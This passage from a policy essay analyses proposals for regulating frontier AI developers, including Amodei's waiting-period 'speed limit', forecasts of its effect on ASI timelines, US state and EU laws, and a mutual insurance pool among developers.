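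Thomas prefers to include start-ups that build frontier models, so that they have a vote, and thinks taking part would cost them little compared with what they spend on computing power. He also wants the supervisor to set the threshold, because existing members would be tempted to move it to suit themselves. The Standards Authority would have no supervisor to do this. If its three founders wrote the rules, Meta would have a sound commercial reason not to join, even if Zuckerberg were wrong that the market already makes developers careful enough.

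Capture can also make rules too weak. The oil industry's standards body set standards that almost every company could already meet, and critics of the AI plan mostly fear the same outcome. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan. One way to test the charge of capture against the large developers is to check whether they want rules that would burden the leader more than its followers. The proposals Amodei published on 30 November do fairly well by that test.

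### Amodei's letter of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asks for public authority over the whole industry. He outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier.

In Parekh's summary, a developer would have to assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of training or internal use. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could then block a release or even a company's private training run. Parekh thinks this comes close to a licence to train, and calls it the essay's most far-reaching idea.

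Amodei had previously considered two ways of setting the pace. One would limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. The other, which he now prefers, would have an agency block a model that reaches a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. The second approach rewards a developer for improving its safeguards, whereas a limit on computing power would slow careful and careless developers alike.

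The speed limit, which is more unusual, would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it to help build the next one. This would mostly burden the company with the best models, since a company further behind would gain less from using its own immediately. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, and may lengthen it later. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, took the difference between 14 days and 60 as a sign of commercial pressure. That is a fair reading, since Amodei would accept roughly 46 or more extra days if his rivals had to wait too, but will not yet accept them alone.

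Amodei has given up more in other ways. He called the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial", and the company moved more than 100 people to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic says the delay did not follow an incident and helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pause in August, which came after a break-in.

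Even the longer wait might not slow AI by much, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model lets a company do two days' research in a day, and the new one would let it do 2.2. Over a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' research instead of 132. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 12 in five or six days. If the new model would have let it do four days' research in a day, the shortfall would be 120, and making it up would take 30 days. The rule therefore slows AI most when each new model is a large improvement on the last.

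*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months in all, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain a year or two. In the forecast, the delays are short because the previous AI model is only slightly worse than the new one. The numbers depend on the forecasting model, but this reason is plausible whichever one is used.

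Other critics were harsher. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Anthropic to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about keeping state laws and liability but considered even Anthropic's best standards badly inadequate. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote in the conservative magazine National Review that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

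OpenAI was at least partly sympathetic. Hours after Amodei's letter, Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman published an essay calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. But Parekh points out that they proposed no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Both companies now think the industry needs a limit, but they disagree about whether anyone should be able to impose it on them.

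Congress will decide whether Amodei's version has a chance. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, which would still need the president's signature.

### Laws that already stand behind the frameworks

Developers' voluntary frameworks already have some legal backing. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and makes failing to follow it an offence. These developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting, and Illinois has its own law, SB 315. These laws turn a company's own promises into duties, so a developer can reduce its duties by promising less, as Anthropic's thin compliance document shows.

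The European Union's AI Act is harder to escape this way. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they have promised to. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is up to $1.5 billion, while California can fine a developer at most $1 million for a single violation.

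The United States has no comparable federal law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, which might include breaking a published safety promise. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department improvised by using export controls to make the company disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, as Thomas recounts. The episode showed that the government can stop a model when it wants to, but it probably did little to strengthen any particular safety norm, because a developer cannot plan around a penalty without knowing what would trigger it.

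### Insuring one another

Developers could also bind each other through insurance, as nuclear operators do through the insurer they own together. Suppose five AI developers set up an insurer that pays up to $10 billion for a disaster caused by any of them. Each of the four careful developers has a 0.5% chance of causing one each year, which adds $50 million to the insurer's expected annual cost. The fifth is careless and has a 2% chance, which adds $200 million.

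If the insurer's five members split the $400 million annual total equally, each pays $80 million. The careless developer could become careful for, say, $100 million a year, but its own premium would fall by only $30 million, so it would have no financial reason to change. If the insurer charged by risk instead, the same improvement would save it $150 million. The careful members would prefer this, because under the equal split each pays $30 million a year for the careless developer's risk. They would also have a reason to demand inspections, which are the only way to find out who is careless.

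This would give an industry body a penalty it could impose routinely, without a boycott or a public quarrel. It would work only if companies faced real liability. Amodei supports this in his letter, insisting that a company that obeys safety laws should still have to pay for harm it causes through carelessness. However, the insurer could not cover losses far above its limit. Five members are also very few for an insurance pool, especially if their models resemble each other and share the same flaw.

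A careless AI developer could decline to join the standards body and go uninsured, but federal law requires American reactor operators to carry insurance. To bind AI developers, the body would need a similar law or customers who refused to buy from uninsured companies.
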